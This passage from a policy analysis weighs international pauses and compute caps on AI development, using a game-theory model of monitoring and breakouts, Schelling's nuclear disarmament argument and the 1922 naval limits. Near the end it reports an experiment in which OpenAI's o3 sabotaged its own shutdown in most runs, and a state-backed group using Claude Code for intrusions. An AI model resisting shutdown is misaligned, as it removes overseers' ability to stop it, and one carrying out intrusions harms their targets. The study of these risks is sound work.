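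Fear would also have to last through changes of government, since American voters would choose a president at least twice between the signing and 2040. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics and greed.

### Keeping the chips or dismantling them

The AI Futures Project also outlines Plan S, a much longer halt, and one author says in the discussion that it might be better than Plan A. Supporters hope it would gain more than 25 years. In one version, governments would dismantle the chip supply chain, which would crash the stock market and require large payments to the affected companies.

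With the chip industry gone, an open breakout might take a decade or more, as the MIRI team estimated, rather than the days or weeks in the table above. But a small hidden project would matter more than in Plan A. One of the scenario's authors notes that 100,000 secret chips would bring little advantage in Plan A but might make their owner dominant in a world that had given up all other chips.

A critic in the same discussion replies that a secret project would be harder to exploit in such a world. Chips mostly wear out after about five years, and there would be no factories to make replacements. The owner would also have to build robots and data centres from scratch, which spies would notice and rivals could bomb. The critic estimates a more than 70% chance that espionage would uncover the project. Under Plan A, a cleverer secret AI might help its owner seize a few percent of an enormous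 declared stock of chips, along with an existing robot economy.

A commenter in *What's the plan for Plan A legislation* argues that a ban on all AI progress cannot last for millennia, and that when it ends the world would face the same choices, perhaps with a stronger China. Supporters reply that people could use the time to prepare, for instance by finding ways to raise human intelligence. One of the scenario's authors doubts that such methods could reach most of the population within 30 years.

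Forethought leans towards a middle course in which governments would stop building data centres and chip factories, keep the chips they have, and let algorithms improve slowly. A participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion thinks heavy restrictions on compute supply might gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. The main drawback is safety, because developers would have to rely on models that reason in neuralese sooner than under Plan A, though Forethought thinks they will have to learn to control such models eventually. Better algorithms would also probably leak to hidden projects. Forethought would reduce the damage by favouring algorithms that work only on large clusters and by tailoring software so closely to its chips that it would run badly on any others.

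Forethought is not sure which course is safer, but it would start by limiting hardware because that choice is easier to reverse. Governments that later wanted more compute could build it within a few years. Under Plan A, if a government discovered in 2033 that its rival could fool the inspectors, it would have to persuade companies to scrap most of the world's computers.

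## A game-theory model of how long a pause can hold

Forethought's warning about dry tinder is a recent version of an old objection to pausing AI. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines an overhang as how much leading laboratories could quickly improve their systems' capabilities, especially by training with more compute, if they wanted to and the rules allowed it. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* describes the usual example, a five-year worldwide ban on AI progress during which chips keep improving. Once the ban ended, developers could train much larger models, and years of progress might happen in a short time.

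The historical evidence for such jumps is thin. The essay found no clear example in other technologies, although its discussion on LessWrong mentions a partial one in land speed records and a possible one in the US navy between the world wars. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* points out that a pause would slow several inputs at once, so a surplus of chips would not remove the other bottlenecks. A reader of Forethought's post adds that extra chips can't speed up some steps, such as an experiment that needs a week to give a result.

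These replies make a sudden leap less likely, but even a modest speed-up can break an agreement between rivals if it leaves the victim of a breakout too little time to respond. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how quickly that time shrinks during a pause and how long two governments would keep paying to monitor each other.

### How long a follower needs to catch up

In Gan's main example, two countries agree to stop making AI more capable for 36 months. One is six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumes, it can advance through its own research and through diffusion, picking up methods the leader has already discovered. Diffusion supplies 81% of its progress at first, but the follower has less left to copy as it gets closer to the leader.

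A simplified version with research at a steady speed shows the effect. Suppose the gap between the countries is 100 points. The follower starts by closing it at about 17 points a month, of which 13 come from copying and a little over 3 from its own research. At that speed it would catch up in six months. By the time the gap is 50 points, however, copying brings in less than 7 points a month, and close to the end almost nothing. The time it needs is

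catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ

where δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month and u is the ratio of copying to own research at the start. With δ at 0.133 and u at 3.9, the answer is 12 months. Gan fitted the full model to this figure, which is a judgement by the AI Futures Project and not a measurement.

In the example, compute doubles every six months, whether or not anyone is using it to develop AI. Gan assumes that four times as much compute makes research only twice as fast, so a country's potential research speed doubles each year. Neither country's AI improves during the pause, so nothing visible changes. But a secret programme that starts after 12 months needs only 8.61 months to catch up, and one that starts after 24 months needs 5.74.

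This effect is weaker than the one Forethought describes. A hundredfold increase in compute makes research 10 times faster under Gan's rule and 25 times faster under the rule Forethought uses. In the first two years of the pause, compute grows sixteenfold and potential research speed grows fourfold. The catch-up time only halves, however, because more chips don't help the follower copy faster.

### The four payoffs

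Each government can keep to the pause or secretly advance. Gan gives the outcomes these values:

| Outcome | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both pause | 2.5 each |
| One advances and the other does not respond | 3.2 for the one that advances, 0.6 for the one that waits |
| Both race | 1.0 each |

The numbers come from a few assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to each government, and strategic control over the rival is worth another 4. The two expect to share control equally unless one breaks out successfully. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI lowers a government's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

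cooperation: 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5

unanswered breakout: 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2

race: 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0

waiting: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated than if both defected. A side that advances gets 3.2 instead of 2.5 if its rival pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if its rival advances. Without monitoring, both therefore advance and get 1.0 each, although they would get 2.5 each if both paused.

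### Two bounds on monitoring

Before the pause begins, the leader proposes a level of monitoring, m, and the follower accepts or refuses. If the follower refuses, the two governments race. The level m is the monthly rate at which inspectors would find a secret programme if there was one, so at m = 0.05 they would take 20 months on average. Monitoring lowers each government's payoff by 27 × m.

The victim has a limited time to act on a finding, which Gan calls the response window, w. If the follower breaks out, w is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart, and the main example sets the restart time to zero. If the finding comes within the window, the leader resumes development and both countries end up in a race. The threat to resume is believable because racing is worth 1.0 to the leader and waiting only 0.6.

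A cheater escapes detection throughout the window with probability e^(−mw). It then gets 3.2, and otherwise 1.0. Cheating doesn't pay if this gamble is worth no more than the 2.5 from cooperation:

3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

e^(−mw) ≤ 1.5 / 2.2

m ≥ 0.383 / w

The last step takes natural logarithms, and ln(2.2/1.5) is 0.383. A shorter window requires more monitoring to deter a breakout.

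The second bound comes from consent. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither government will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring:

27 × m ≤ 1.5

m ≤ 0.0556

At that level, inspectors would take 18 months on average to find a secret programme. The two bounds meet when 0.383 / w equals 0.0556, which gives a window, w, of 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, the monitoring needed to prevent cheating costs more than the agreement is worth.

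| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Least monitoring that deters | Payoff after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9, just over halfway through the planned pause. Inspectors could still deter a breakout at month 24, but paying them would leave each government with a payoff of 0.699, compared with 1.0 from racing.

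Deterrence in this sense is weak. At the threshold, a breakout still succeeds 68% of the time, because 1.5/2.2 is 0.68. Cheating is deterred only because a cheater loses more if caught than it gains if it escapes. To keep the chance of a successful breakout below 10%, a government would need six times as much monitoring at the start, which would reduce its payoff by about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperating. Even with the most monitoring that both governments would find worthwhile, a breakout has a 51% chance of success on the first day. Few leaders would feel secure with those odds, although a rival that calculated as Gan assumes would comply.

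A treaty can't rely on one fixed inspection standard either. Finding a secret programme within ten months is soon enough if the programme starts on the first day, when the follower needs 12 months to catch up. If it starts a year later, ten months is too slow by more than a month. The treaty could tighten the standard over time or plan an earlier restart. A pause shorter than 12 months would not give this follower time to overtake, even if nobody noticed its cheating.

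### What would change the date

Whether the governments sign the agreement, and how long it holds, depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. If the cost halves, a window of 3.45 months is enough and the agreement holds until month 31.8. By then so little of the pause remains that development would restart before a cheater could catch up. If the cost doubles, the agreement needs a window of almost 14 months, and the two governments never sign. They sign only if the cost is no more than about 75% above Gan's baseline, which counts only the resources that monitoring uses up. If governments also count the secrets they would expose, as Coe and Vaynman argue they do, the cost could easily exceed that limit.

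A slow response has a similar effect. If the leader needs one month to restart, the date moves forward from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and if it needs two, to month 10.9. With a five-month delay, like the victim's in the first section's example, the agreement would last about two weeks. This is a strong reason to keep research teams ready during a pause.

Gan also considers an agreement in which both countries promise to do the same safety research and let inspectors check it. In the main example, the follower's safety knowledge grows only half as fast as the leader's. If it grew as fast, the chance of a catastrophe over a 36-month pause and the development that follows would fall from 2.3% to 1.6%, a cut of about a third. Applying the same cut to the 10% risk in the game makes cooperation worth 2.6 instead of 2.5. This reduces the temptation to cheat and increases what each government will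 spend on monitoring, so a window of 5.44 months is enough and the agreement holds until month 25.5. The gain disappears if the extra checks raise monitoring costs by more than 27%. The calculation assumes that the follower matches the leader's safety work completely, which may be harder to verify than whether it is conducting a large training run.

The growth rate of compute affects how long the agreement lasts about as much as the cost of monitoring does. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, the agreement ends at month 10.9. Forethought gives a growth rate of about 60% a year for Plan A's pause, at which compute would double only every 18 months. Refitting Gan's equations to that rate, with everything else as in the main example, moves the end of the agreement to roughly month 50. After about month 53, too little of the pause would remain for a breakout to succeed, so an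 agreement on these terms would last almost as long as it needed to. For two countries of equal strength, it would last only until about month 31.

### Rivals that are close to equal

A follower that makes its own discoveries benefits fully from the growth of compute and, unlike one that depends on copying, does not slow down as it approaches the leader. Down the table, the rival becomes steadily more like the leader. In the last three rows the two have equal compute and capability, so a secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once. The outcome then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive, which Gan measures in months of full-speed progress.

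| Rival | Window at the start in months | Agreement holds until |
|---|---|---|
| Six months behind, 81% of early progress from copying | 12.0 | Month 18.9 |
| Six months behind, 41% from copying | 7.6 | Month 2.5 |
| Six months behind, half the leader's compute, no copying | 6.0 | Never starts |
| Six months behind, equal compute, no copying | 4.4 | Never starts |
| Equal, and a 6-month lead is decisive | 6.0 | Never starts |
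| Equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.0 | Month 12.4 |
| Equal, and an 18-month lead is decisive | 18.0 | Month 22.8 |

Deterring a follower that has as much compute as the leader takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. Near-equals can therefore reach an agreement only if monitoring is cheap enough. At half the baseline cost, the follower's 4.4 months would exceed the 3.45 the agreement needs.

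China's lag of about seven months is close to the one in the top row, but the follower in that row does only as much research of its own as a country with 1.7% of the leader's compute. China has far more than that, so the lower rows may describe it better. Plan A would also raise China's compute from about a tenth of America's to more than half. Under Gan's formula for a follower that copies nothing, this increase alone would shorten the window at the start of a pause from 11.3 months to 5.7, which is too short for the baseline agreement.

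A larger lead does not always make a pause last longer. Gan's main example assumes that each country could expect half of the control in a race, and the agreement ends at month 18.9. If the leader could expect 55%, the follower would gain less from cooperating and have more reason to cheat, so the agreement would end at month 10.8. At 60%, it would end at month 2.9. Real leads probably both lengthen the window and improve the leader's odds in a race, but Gan does not calculate the combined effect.

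In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Stafford and Trager (2022) find a different reason why a lead can be too large. They model a trade instead of a pause. The laggard gives up its own research, and the leader hands over an older discovery each time it makes a new one. The leader is then sure to reach the most powerful AI first, while the laggard gets useful technology without paying for the research. If either side breaks the deal, both return to racing permanently.

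In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the gap between the leader and the laggard is measured in discoveries. When the laggard is one discovery behind, it prefers to race because it has a good chance of overtaking. When it is three behind, the leader prefers to race because the laggard is no longer much of a threat. Both accept the trade only at a gap of two. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It appears when the ordinary benefits of AI are large enough that even a laggard with no hope of winning would keep researching. If those benefits are small, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up, so a large gap prevents the race.

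High stakes can give the leader a reason to share. If losing the race would do each side much less harm, the leader in the example has no reason to share anything, however large or small the gap. The leader shares because it fears losing, just as the superpowers offered civilian nuclear technology in the Non-Proliferation Treaty partly because several other countries were close to building a bomb.

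A discovery in this model doesn't correspond to any number of months, so nobody can say whether a seven-month gap between the United States and China is too small, too large or about right. In both models, very close rivals are hard to reconcile. An agreement in Gan's game needs monitoring, because a cheater who is never caught keeps everything. In Stafford and Trager's model, an agreement may hold without monitoring if the decisive discovery is far away or accidents are likely. The laggard may then have little to gain from secret research, since it would pay for the research and risk losing the technology it receives for free. A compute cap that came with shared technology would give the weaker side a similar reason to comply.

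### When only one country slows down

Gan also runs the model without an agreement, with the leader adopting safety rules while the follower races. If neither slows down, the overall chance of a catastrophe is 80%. One rule slows the leader's development just enough to keep the monthly risk from its own AI under a ceiling. Considered alone, the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe falls from 75% to 65%, but with the follower racing, the overall chance rises from 80% to 97%. Another rule makes the leader's researchers work with AI models that are several months old. It lowers the leader's own risk to 68% but raises the overall risk to 87%.

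Both rules cause most of their delay late in development, when AI is most capable and most dangerous. This gives the follower time to catch up, leaving the world with two highly dangerous programmes instead of one. A rule that spreads the delay evenly does much better. If the leader devotes 5% of its compute to making AI more capable and 25% to safety throughout, the global risk falls to 41%. A 12-month pause by the leader alone, with its research compute moved to safety, lowers the risk to 29%, but any longer pause would let the follower overtake. Two countries that pause together can pause for longer. If both comply, the risk is 27% after a joint pause of 12 months and 7% after one of 24 months.

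These figures optimistically assume that the first country to finish developing its AI can make the other's harmless. Without that assumption, the leader's 12-month pause leaves a 94% chance of catastrophe and the joint 24-month pause leaves 79%. The ranking of the domestic rules is also less clear, because almost every case ends badly. Gan's warning about late slowdowns is still useful, since a government under pressure at home might choose them.

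Slowing the follower lengthens the response window. Halving its copying rate, for example through better security at the leader's laboratories, adds 2.9 months to its catch-up time. Halving the growth of its research capacity, as chip controls might do, adds 1.3 months. An agreement can combine either measure with a pause.

### What the model leaves out

Gan chose the payoffs to illustrate the argument, and the dates depend heavily on them, so the shrinking window is a more dependable result than any particular date. The game assumes a 40% risk from a race, half the 80% in Gan's simulation. With the simulated risks, a race at the start would be so dangerous that the leader would rather be overtaken than resume, so its threat to resume can't deter a breakout, however good the monitoring. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough for the threat to work, and the agreement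 holds from then until month 10.4. If a race carries only a 28% risk, governments gain so little from cooperating that the agreement ends almost immediately.

In the model, being overtaken also counts as a decisive loss, even if it is temporary. If the follower cheats from the first day and nobody notices, it passes the leader after a year. But the leader does research much faster, so if it restarts on schedule at month 36, it still reaches the final stage of development first, at month 39.6. A breakout therefore matters only if the follower can use its temporary lead, for instance to attack or to make demands. Fearon's doubts about what AI can do to a nuclear power apply especially strongly to a lead that lasts a couple of years at most and ends before superintelligence.

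The model also assumes that the compute available to a secret programme grows each year in step with the country's whole stock of chips. This is reasonable if the cheater diverts declared chips without the inspectors noticing, but less convincing for a hidden site that gets no new chips. If the compute available for cheating stops growing, the response window stops shrinking. A limit on total chips, such as the production cap that the MIRI draft allows, would therefore address the problem directly, whereas a ban on large training runs would leave it in place. However, Gan assumes that algorithms are frozen along with capability. If companies keep publishing better methods during a pause, as they do in Plan A, the window could shrink even with a fixed number of chips.

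Inspectors in the game never raise a false alarm. If real inspectors did so once every five years on average, there would be a 27% chance of at least one false alarm before month 18.9. A government that responded to each finding by racing, as governments do in the game, could end an agreement that both sides were keeping. Checking each finding first would prevent some of these mistakes but use up part of the window. The governments in the game also don't renew or renegotiate the agreement, which might help them cooperate for longer. Even when the conditions for an agreement are met, each government will still race if it expects the other to.

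In the model, the victim of a breakout can only resume racing or wait. It can't sabotage the cheater's programme or bomb its data centres, so the model can show when an agreement collapses but not when a war starts. If two governments see that their time to respond to each other is running out and end the pause at month 18.9, each still has almost seven months. If they continue the pause without enough monitoring, a government might discover at month 30 that its rival will overtake it within weeks, perhaps leaving too little time to restart its laboratories but enough to attack.

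## Schelling's argument that a disarmed world is more dangerous in a crisis

Gan's game leaves out the use of force. In a 1962 article, "The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament", Thomas Schelling considered how nuclear disarmament would affect the risk of war. He returned to the subject in *A world without nuclear weapons?* (Schelling, 2009), after President Obama and four veteran American statesmen had endorsed a world free of nuclear weapons. He complained that none of them had explained why such a world would be safer than one with a few nuclear weapons left. He expected it to be more dangerous, because countries that had given up their bombs would race to rebuild them in the first serious crisis.

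### The argument in five steps

1. A country that gives up its bombs can still make them. The United States took about five years to build its first two, but Schelling thought India, which had already produced some, might need only a few weeks. He compared such a country to Switzerland, which didn't really have an army but could have one tomorrow if it decided to today.

2. No government can be sure that its rivals have given up everything. The plutonium for one bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of a refrigerator, and a well full of water would hide its radiation. A responsible government would therefore keep some within reach and assume that others had done the same.

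3. A major war, or the threat of one, would start a race to rebuild. Nobody had a nuclear weapon in 1939, but the United States invented the bomb and used it before the war ended.

4. The first country to finish would have a decisive advantage. It could bomb its rival's laboratories, or threaten to, and demand that the rival let in teams to find and wreck them.

5. The means of rebuilding would be vulnerable to attack. Every former nuclear power would keep a list of its rivals' facilities, ready to strike them before the race was over.

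None of this requires an aggressive government. A frightened one will rebuild if

chance that the rival is rebuilding × loss from finishing second > cost of rebuilding needlessly

Suppose finishing second would do a government 100 units of harm, and rebuilding when its rival hasn't started would do it 10, because that would wreck the treaty. The government should rebuild if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that its rival has started. The rival makes the same calculation, and each knows the other is making it.

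Schelling had seen this pattern in the outbreak of the First World War. In a passage from his book *Arms and Influence*, reprinted in Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it* (2026), he describes how railways and army reserves made mobilization hard and dangerous to stop once it had begun. Germany's war plan depended on victories before Russia's larger army was ready, so Germany would give up its main advantage if it waited for diplomacy.

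### Why zero differs from a small number

Schelling supported large cuts in nuclear arsenals and objected only to abolishing them. He names Charles Glaser's *The Instability of Small Numbers Revisited* (2008) as one of the few works that openly questioned abolition. In *Shared responsibilities for nuclear disarmament* (2009), Sagan describes the "instability of small numbers" as the fear that conventional wars would break out in a disarmed world and set off a rearmament race, and that the better-prepared government would then use its weapons first and win.

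The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn explained in 1960 that a government can correct a violation only if the violation is small compared with the forces both sides already have. Ten hidden bombs add 1% to an arsenal of 1,000 and 50% to an arsenal of 20, and if nobody else has any, they give their owner a monopoly. For the same reason, hidden chips are more dangerous under the MIRI draft than under Plan A.

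### Replies to Schelling

Jonathan Schell, a writer and disarmament campaigner, had proposed using the ability to rearm as a deterrent in *The Abolition* (1984). *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (Ford 2010) quotes Schell's slogan that "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint". Schell accepted that countries could rebuild their bombs, but denied that the first to finish would gain a decisive advantage, because its victim would soon have bombs too. If the loss from finishing second were therefore 15 rather than 100, a government would have reason to rebuild only if it thought its rival was at least 67% likely to have started.

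The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, an American plan of 1946, had used similar logic. It proposed that an international authority own the world's nuclear plants and spread them among the main powers. If one country seized the plants on its territory, the others could seize theirs, so no country would gain much by going first.

Michael Mazarr, who edited a 1997 book on "virtual nuclear arsenals", would let countries keep warheads, missiles and guidance systems but store them separately. They could reassemble a few dozen weapons within days or weeks. Mazarr denied that a race to reassemble them would end in an attack, because he thought governments were highly unlikely to plan on firing each weapon as soon as it was ready. Ford, a former US nonproliferation envoy, finds little basis for this confidence. He argues that a government that was losing a war and briefly had the world's only usable bombs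 might ignore its written doctrine.

Both schemes work only if the means of rebuilding can survive an attack. To stop a missile on a submarine at sea, an enemy has to destroy the missile or find the submarine, but it can stop a missile kept in pieces on land by attacking the warhead store, the assembly plant or the road between them. The physicists Sidney Drell and Raymond Jeanloz suggested deep tunnels, but Ford points out that the whole system would still have to work together after an attack. Inspection also makes it harder to hide the warheads because, as Schelling noted, inspectors have to know where they are.

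The political scientist Kenneth Waltz doubted that factories could deter anyone, since only the weapons they make can threaten an enemy. He also worried that an aggressor could seize a city such as Hamburg before the victim had rebuilt its arsenal, and that the victim would later have to risk nuclear war to get it back.

George Perkovich and James Acton's *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons* (2008) focuses on the ability to make bombs quickly. According to Sagan, they think the nuclear powers are unlikely to disarm completely while many other countries could get bomb material from their own uranium or plutonium plants. International control of these plants would not erase anyone's knowledge, but it would make rebuilding slower and easier to notice. They concede that abolition may be impossible without such control, so their reply does not answer Schelling's argument where control is absent.

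Bollfrass (2009) replies to Schelling in *Freezer Burn, Part II* that only the United States and Russia could hide enough material to matter. He also denies that a few bombs can win a war, arguing that destroying cities has never won one. In the American Civil War, for instance, Union troops burned Atlanta, but the South gave up only when its armies were surrounded. This misses part of Schelling's argument, because Schelling expected the first bombs to fall on the rival's nuclear facilities. Bollfrass is more persuasive when he says that governments would weigh the costs before rearming, and that a disarmed world would have arranged a swift conventional response to any violation. But he also assumes that the great powers would be on good terms, whereas Schelling's crisis begins after their relations have broken down.

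Governments can also react too little. David Kay, a former weapons inspector whom Ford cites, observed that officials avoid finding violations when finding one would have severe consequences. Allied inspectors ignored German breaches of the Treaty of Versailles for this reason. Governments in a disarmed world might therefore be too relaxed in peacetime and too nervous in a crisis.

### What a state could rebuild under a compute cap

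Schelling thought the useful answer to whether a country "has the bomb" was a schedule of how many weapons it could produce and how soon. The table below shows how a similar schedule might look for a country leaving a compute cap. Its first three rows are rough estimates.

| What the country needs | Time to get it back |
|---|---|
| A stored model | Hours |
| Chips that now serve users | Days to weeks |
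| A research team | A few weeks to 3 months or more |
| A new large data centre | 4 months at the fastest, more often 16 or longer |
| A new power plant above 3 gigawatts | About 5 years, or less with strong government backing |

The last two rows are based on Berg and Ho (2025), *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, which estimates how quickly the American government could expand AI training if it took charge. They calculate that pooling the country's existing chips would by itself give its largest project four to five times as much compute.

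Switching chips from serving users to training would add to this. If Dean and Larsen's hypothetical company stopped serving customers during a slowdown, the share of its compute used for development could rise from 20% to 71%, a factor of about 3.6. If every company did the same and the government pooled the resulting compute, one national project would have 14 to 18 times as much as the largest company had been allowed.

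A conversion on that scale would be hard to hide, because millions of customers would lose their AI services. The other side could start its own conversion within days, so neither would gain much of a lead. But a government might also take chips from civilian services for military planning or intelligence, especially if it feared a war. From outside, this would look much like the start of a breakout.

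Inspectors could slow a conversion by limiting the connections between chips. This would work less well against reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from the results. Much of that work is running the model, which chips with slow connections can do.

The closest equivalent of stored plutonium is a finished model trained with more compute than the cap allows, either in secret or before the cap began. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up a terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Its owner could load it onto chips already serving customers and start using it the same day. A treaty that monitors only training would miss this.

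Restarting AI development takes time, which weakens the claim that any crisis would set off a race. The Cuban missile crisis lasted 13 days. A government that began a ten-week training run on the first day would not have finished it by the end, and would have given its rival another reason for alarm. A long war could allow enough time, as the Second World War did for the atomic bomb. Berg and Ho note that a war over Taiwan could also cut off chip supplies from Nvidia. Both sides would then rely mostly on the chips they already had, and would be more tempted to convert them to AI development.

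### Could a lead of a few months work like a first bomb?

A country with the only atomic bomb knows roughly what the bomb will do, as does its enemy, but a country whose AI is a few months ahead may not know what its lead allows it to do until it tries to use it. It would also struggle to make credible threats. To prove that it could shut down a rival's power grid, for instance, it might have to reveal the software flaw it planned to use, and the rival would repair it.

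The lead would be more useful for a surprise attack on the rival's ability to restart. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased model Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, take this as a sign that a private firm can now produce cyber weapons on a scale beyond that of states. They also describe a campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group let Anthropic's Claude Code do 80% to 90% of the work of spying on about 30 targets. Only about four of the intrusions succeeded. (Claude also wrote most of this part of the paper, as Dodge and Hochberg disclose.)

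A success rate of four in 30 is useful to a spy but too low for a government that must disable nearly all of its rival's data centres at once. Judging by Mythos, the odds could improve quickly, and a country under a cap might be defending itself with older models. Even a successful attack might interrupt the rival's work for only a few weeks, since malware can stop chips more easily than destroy them.

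The biggest difference from Schelling's disarmed world is that both sides would still have nuclear weapons. The first country to build a bomb in a disarmed world would face a rival with none, but a country with an AI lead of a few months would face a rival with hundreds or thousands of warheads. Fearon's doubts about what AI can do to a nuclear power therefore apply here too.

### Would the capacity to restart deter a breakout?

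A government could spread its capacity to restart over many sites, so that a rival planning a breakout would expect it to catch up. Suppose it has ten equal data centres, and each needs working chips, power, software and staff. If each of these four things has an 80% chance of surviving an attack, a whole site has a 41% chance:

0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41

If the sites failed independently, the chance of losing all ten would be only 0.5%, and on average about four would survive. That would be enough for nuclear missiles, since four-tenths of a large arsenal could still destroy the attacker's cities. AI development needs a larger share to survive, because the victim has to keep pace with its rival. If quadrupling compute doubles research speed, as Gan assumes, a victim left with 41% of its chips would work at 64% of its former speed, and an undamaged rival would pull further ahead every month.

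The sites might not fail independently either. If all ten ran the same software, one flaw could disable them together. Using different software and keeping some chips disconnected from any network would help, as would the reserves in "cold storage" that Plan A allows. The registers in the MIRI draft would make the problem worse, because a rival could use them to find targets.

Dispersed capacity would therefore discourage a breakout that relied on the victim responding slowly. It would be less of a deterrent to one that began with an attack on the victim's data centres, so deterrence would still depend mainly on the threat of ordinary military retaliation. As a pause went on, Gan's shrinking window would also leave the victim less time to use any capacity that survived.

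A rival may mistake the capacity to restart for preparation to cheat. *Strategic stability and its limits*, an essay on Schelling's influence, finds tensions and even contradictions in the idea of strategic stability. Schelling himself acknowledged one of them, that efforts to increase readiness in a crisis should be invisible, so that they don't alarm the enemy, but also visible enough that the enemy can tell when nobody is making them. He thought most strategists had settled on keeping such last-minute efforts to a minimum.

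Schelling's argument favours a cap that lets laboratories keep working at a limited pace over one that closes them. A laboratory already running has less to mobilize in a crisis. It also keeps its staff, so the government has less reason to restart early for fear that restarting will take too long. The drawback is that the permitted work keeps improving methods that a cheater could use.

Governments could also agree in advance on how to restart. Michael O'Hanlon argues in a 2012 Brookings paper that a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons should include clear rules for how the major powers could rearm after a violation. Schelling similarly, though briefly, suggested that in a crisis already under way, both sides could build small deterrent forces under the supervision of the inspectors who had been checking their disarmament. Under an AI treaty, a government that resumed development after finding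 a hidden training run could likewise stop at the violator's level and keep the inspectors in place. The violator might still expel the inspectors, but it would then lose its own view of the other side's programme.

### Critics who call a cap one-sided

The critics in earlier sections mostly think a cap is fragile because the reward for leaving it grows with time. Many supporters accept this and treat a cap as a temporary measure until researchers can make advanced AI safe. Michaela Dodge, of the National Institute for Public Policy in the United States, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several chip companies, oppose limits of any length. They argue that American courts would enforce a treaty against American companies while the Chinese Communist Party ignored it at home. They also argue that China, which is behind in AI models and hardware, gains if everyone else slows down.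 Finally, they say a country that obeys a treaty learns less about the forbidden technology than one that cheats, so the honest side would be worse placed to restart.

Dodge and Hochberg consider verification impossible because the same model can switch from writing a legal brief to writing a phishing campaign "with no inspectable change in inventory". This is a good objection to a ban on particular uses, but much of it doesn't apply to a compute cap, since inspectors count chips and check the size of training runs. Sastry and colleagues proposed regulating compute for that reason. Dodge and Hochberg reply, in effect, that restricted chips can be obtained despite controls. They cite fraud charges in Singapore over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and at least 11 Chinese organisations that sought access to such chips through cloud services.

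Their own policy also depends on controlling chips. They want the United States and its allies to deny China advanced hardware, including chips already sold, and think this could preserve the Western advantage for up to ten years. If officials can track chips well enough to enforce export controls, their records would also help treaty inspectors. Export controls need only the cooperation of allies, whereas a cap requires access to Chinese data centres, but the smuggling that Dodge and Hochberg describe weakens both.

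Their main historical example also points to a different problem. They say that other governments knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to act. Those governments needed a response they were willing to carry out, and neither better inspection nor declaring inspection impossible would have helped. This is a reason to settle the response to a breach before a cap comes into force.

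Dodge and Hochberg conclude that the United States should go "as quickly as possible". Yet they report a Palisade Research experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when explicitly told to allow it. They say this makes it extremely important to control the spread of such systems, but they don't weigh the danger that the leading country might lose control of its own systems.

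Schelling's argument gives limited support to this conclusion. He was defending an existing peace, in which nuclear weapons had gone unused for more than 63 years and the main powers had learned to protect their forces against a first strike. He did not want to give up that "nuclear quiet" for a world of hurried rearmament. An open AI race has no such record and no equivalent of the missile submarine, which can survive a first strike, so the nervous world he feared could come about without any cap.

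## The Washington naval limits, 1922 to 1936

From 1922 to 1936, the main naval powers accepted a numerical cap on battleships, their strongest weapon, which makes the period a real case to compare with Schelling's hypothetical disarmed world. Five years after the cap lapsed, Japan attacked the United States and Britain, which had also been bound by it.

### The race and the bargain

In 1916 the United States began a programme to build 16 capital ships (battleships and the faster, more lightly armoured battlecruisers). Japan's navy responded with a plan for 16 of its own. According to *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, by the naval historian John Maurer in The National Interest, Japan's naval budget grew more than fivefold between 1915 and 1921, to almost a third of government spending. In Britain, where the economy shrank by almost 10% in 1921, Prime Minister David Lloyd George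 feared that a naval race with America would end in war, as the one with Germany had.

The US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington in November 1921 by naming the ships he wanted the United States, Britain and Japan to scrap. The United States would give up 15 ships under construction, on which it had already spent $330 million, and 15 old ones. With the British and Japanese shares, the total came to 66 ships and nearly 1.9 million tons. Hughes argued that each building programme leads to another, so the only way out was to stop at once. He based each country's allowance on its existing fleet. The opening speeches and the American plan are in Harding and Hughes (1921), *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*.

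Five countries signed the treaty in February 1922. The text in *Foreign Relations of the United States* (1922) sets these totals:

| Limit in tons | United States | Britain | Japan | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 175,000 |
| Aircraft carriers | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |

No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns above 16 inches, and with a few exceptions the signatories could not start building any for ten years. They had to disable the discarded ships within six months, and sink them, break them up or convert them into targets within 18 months.

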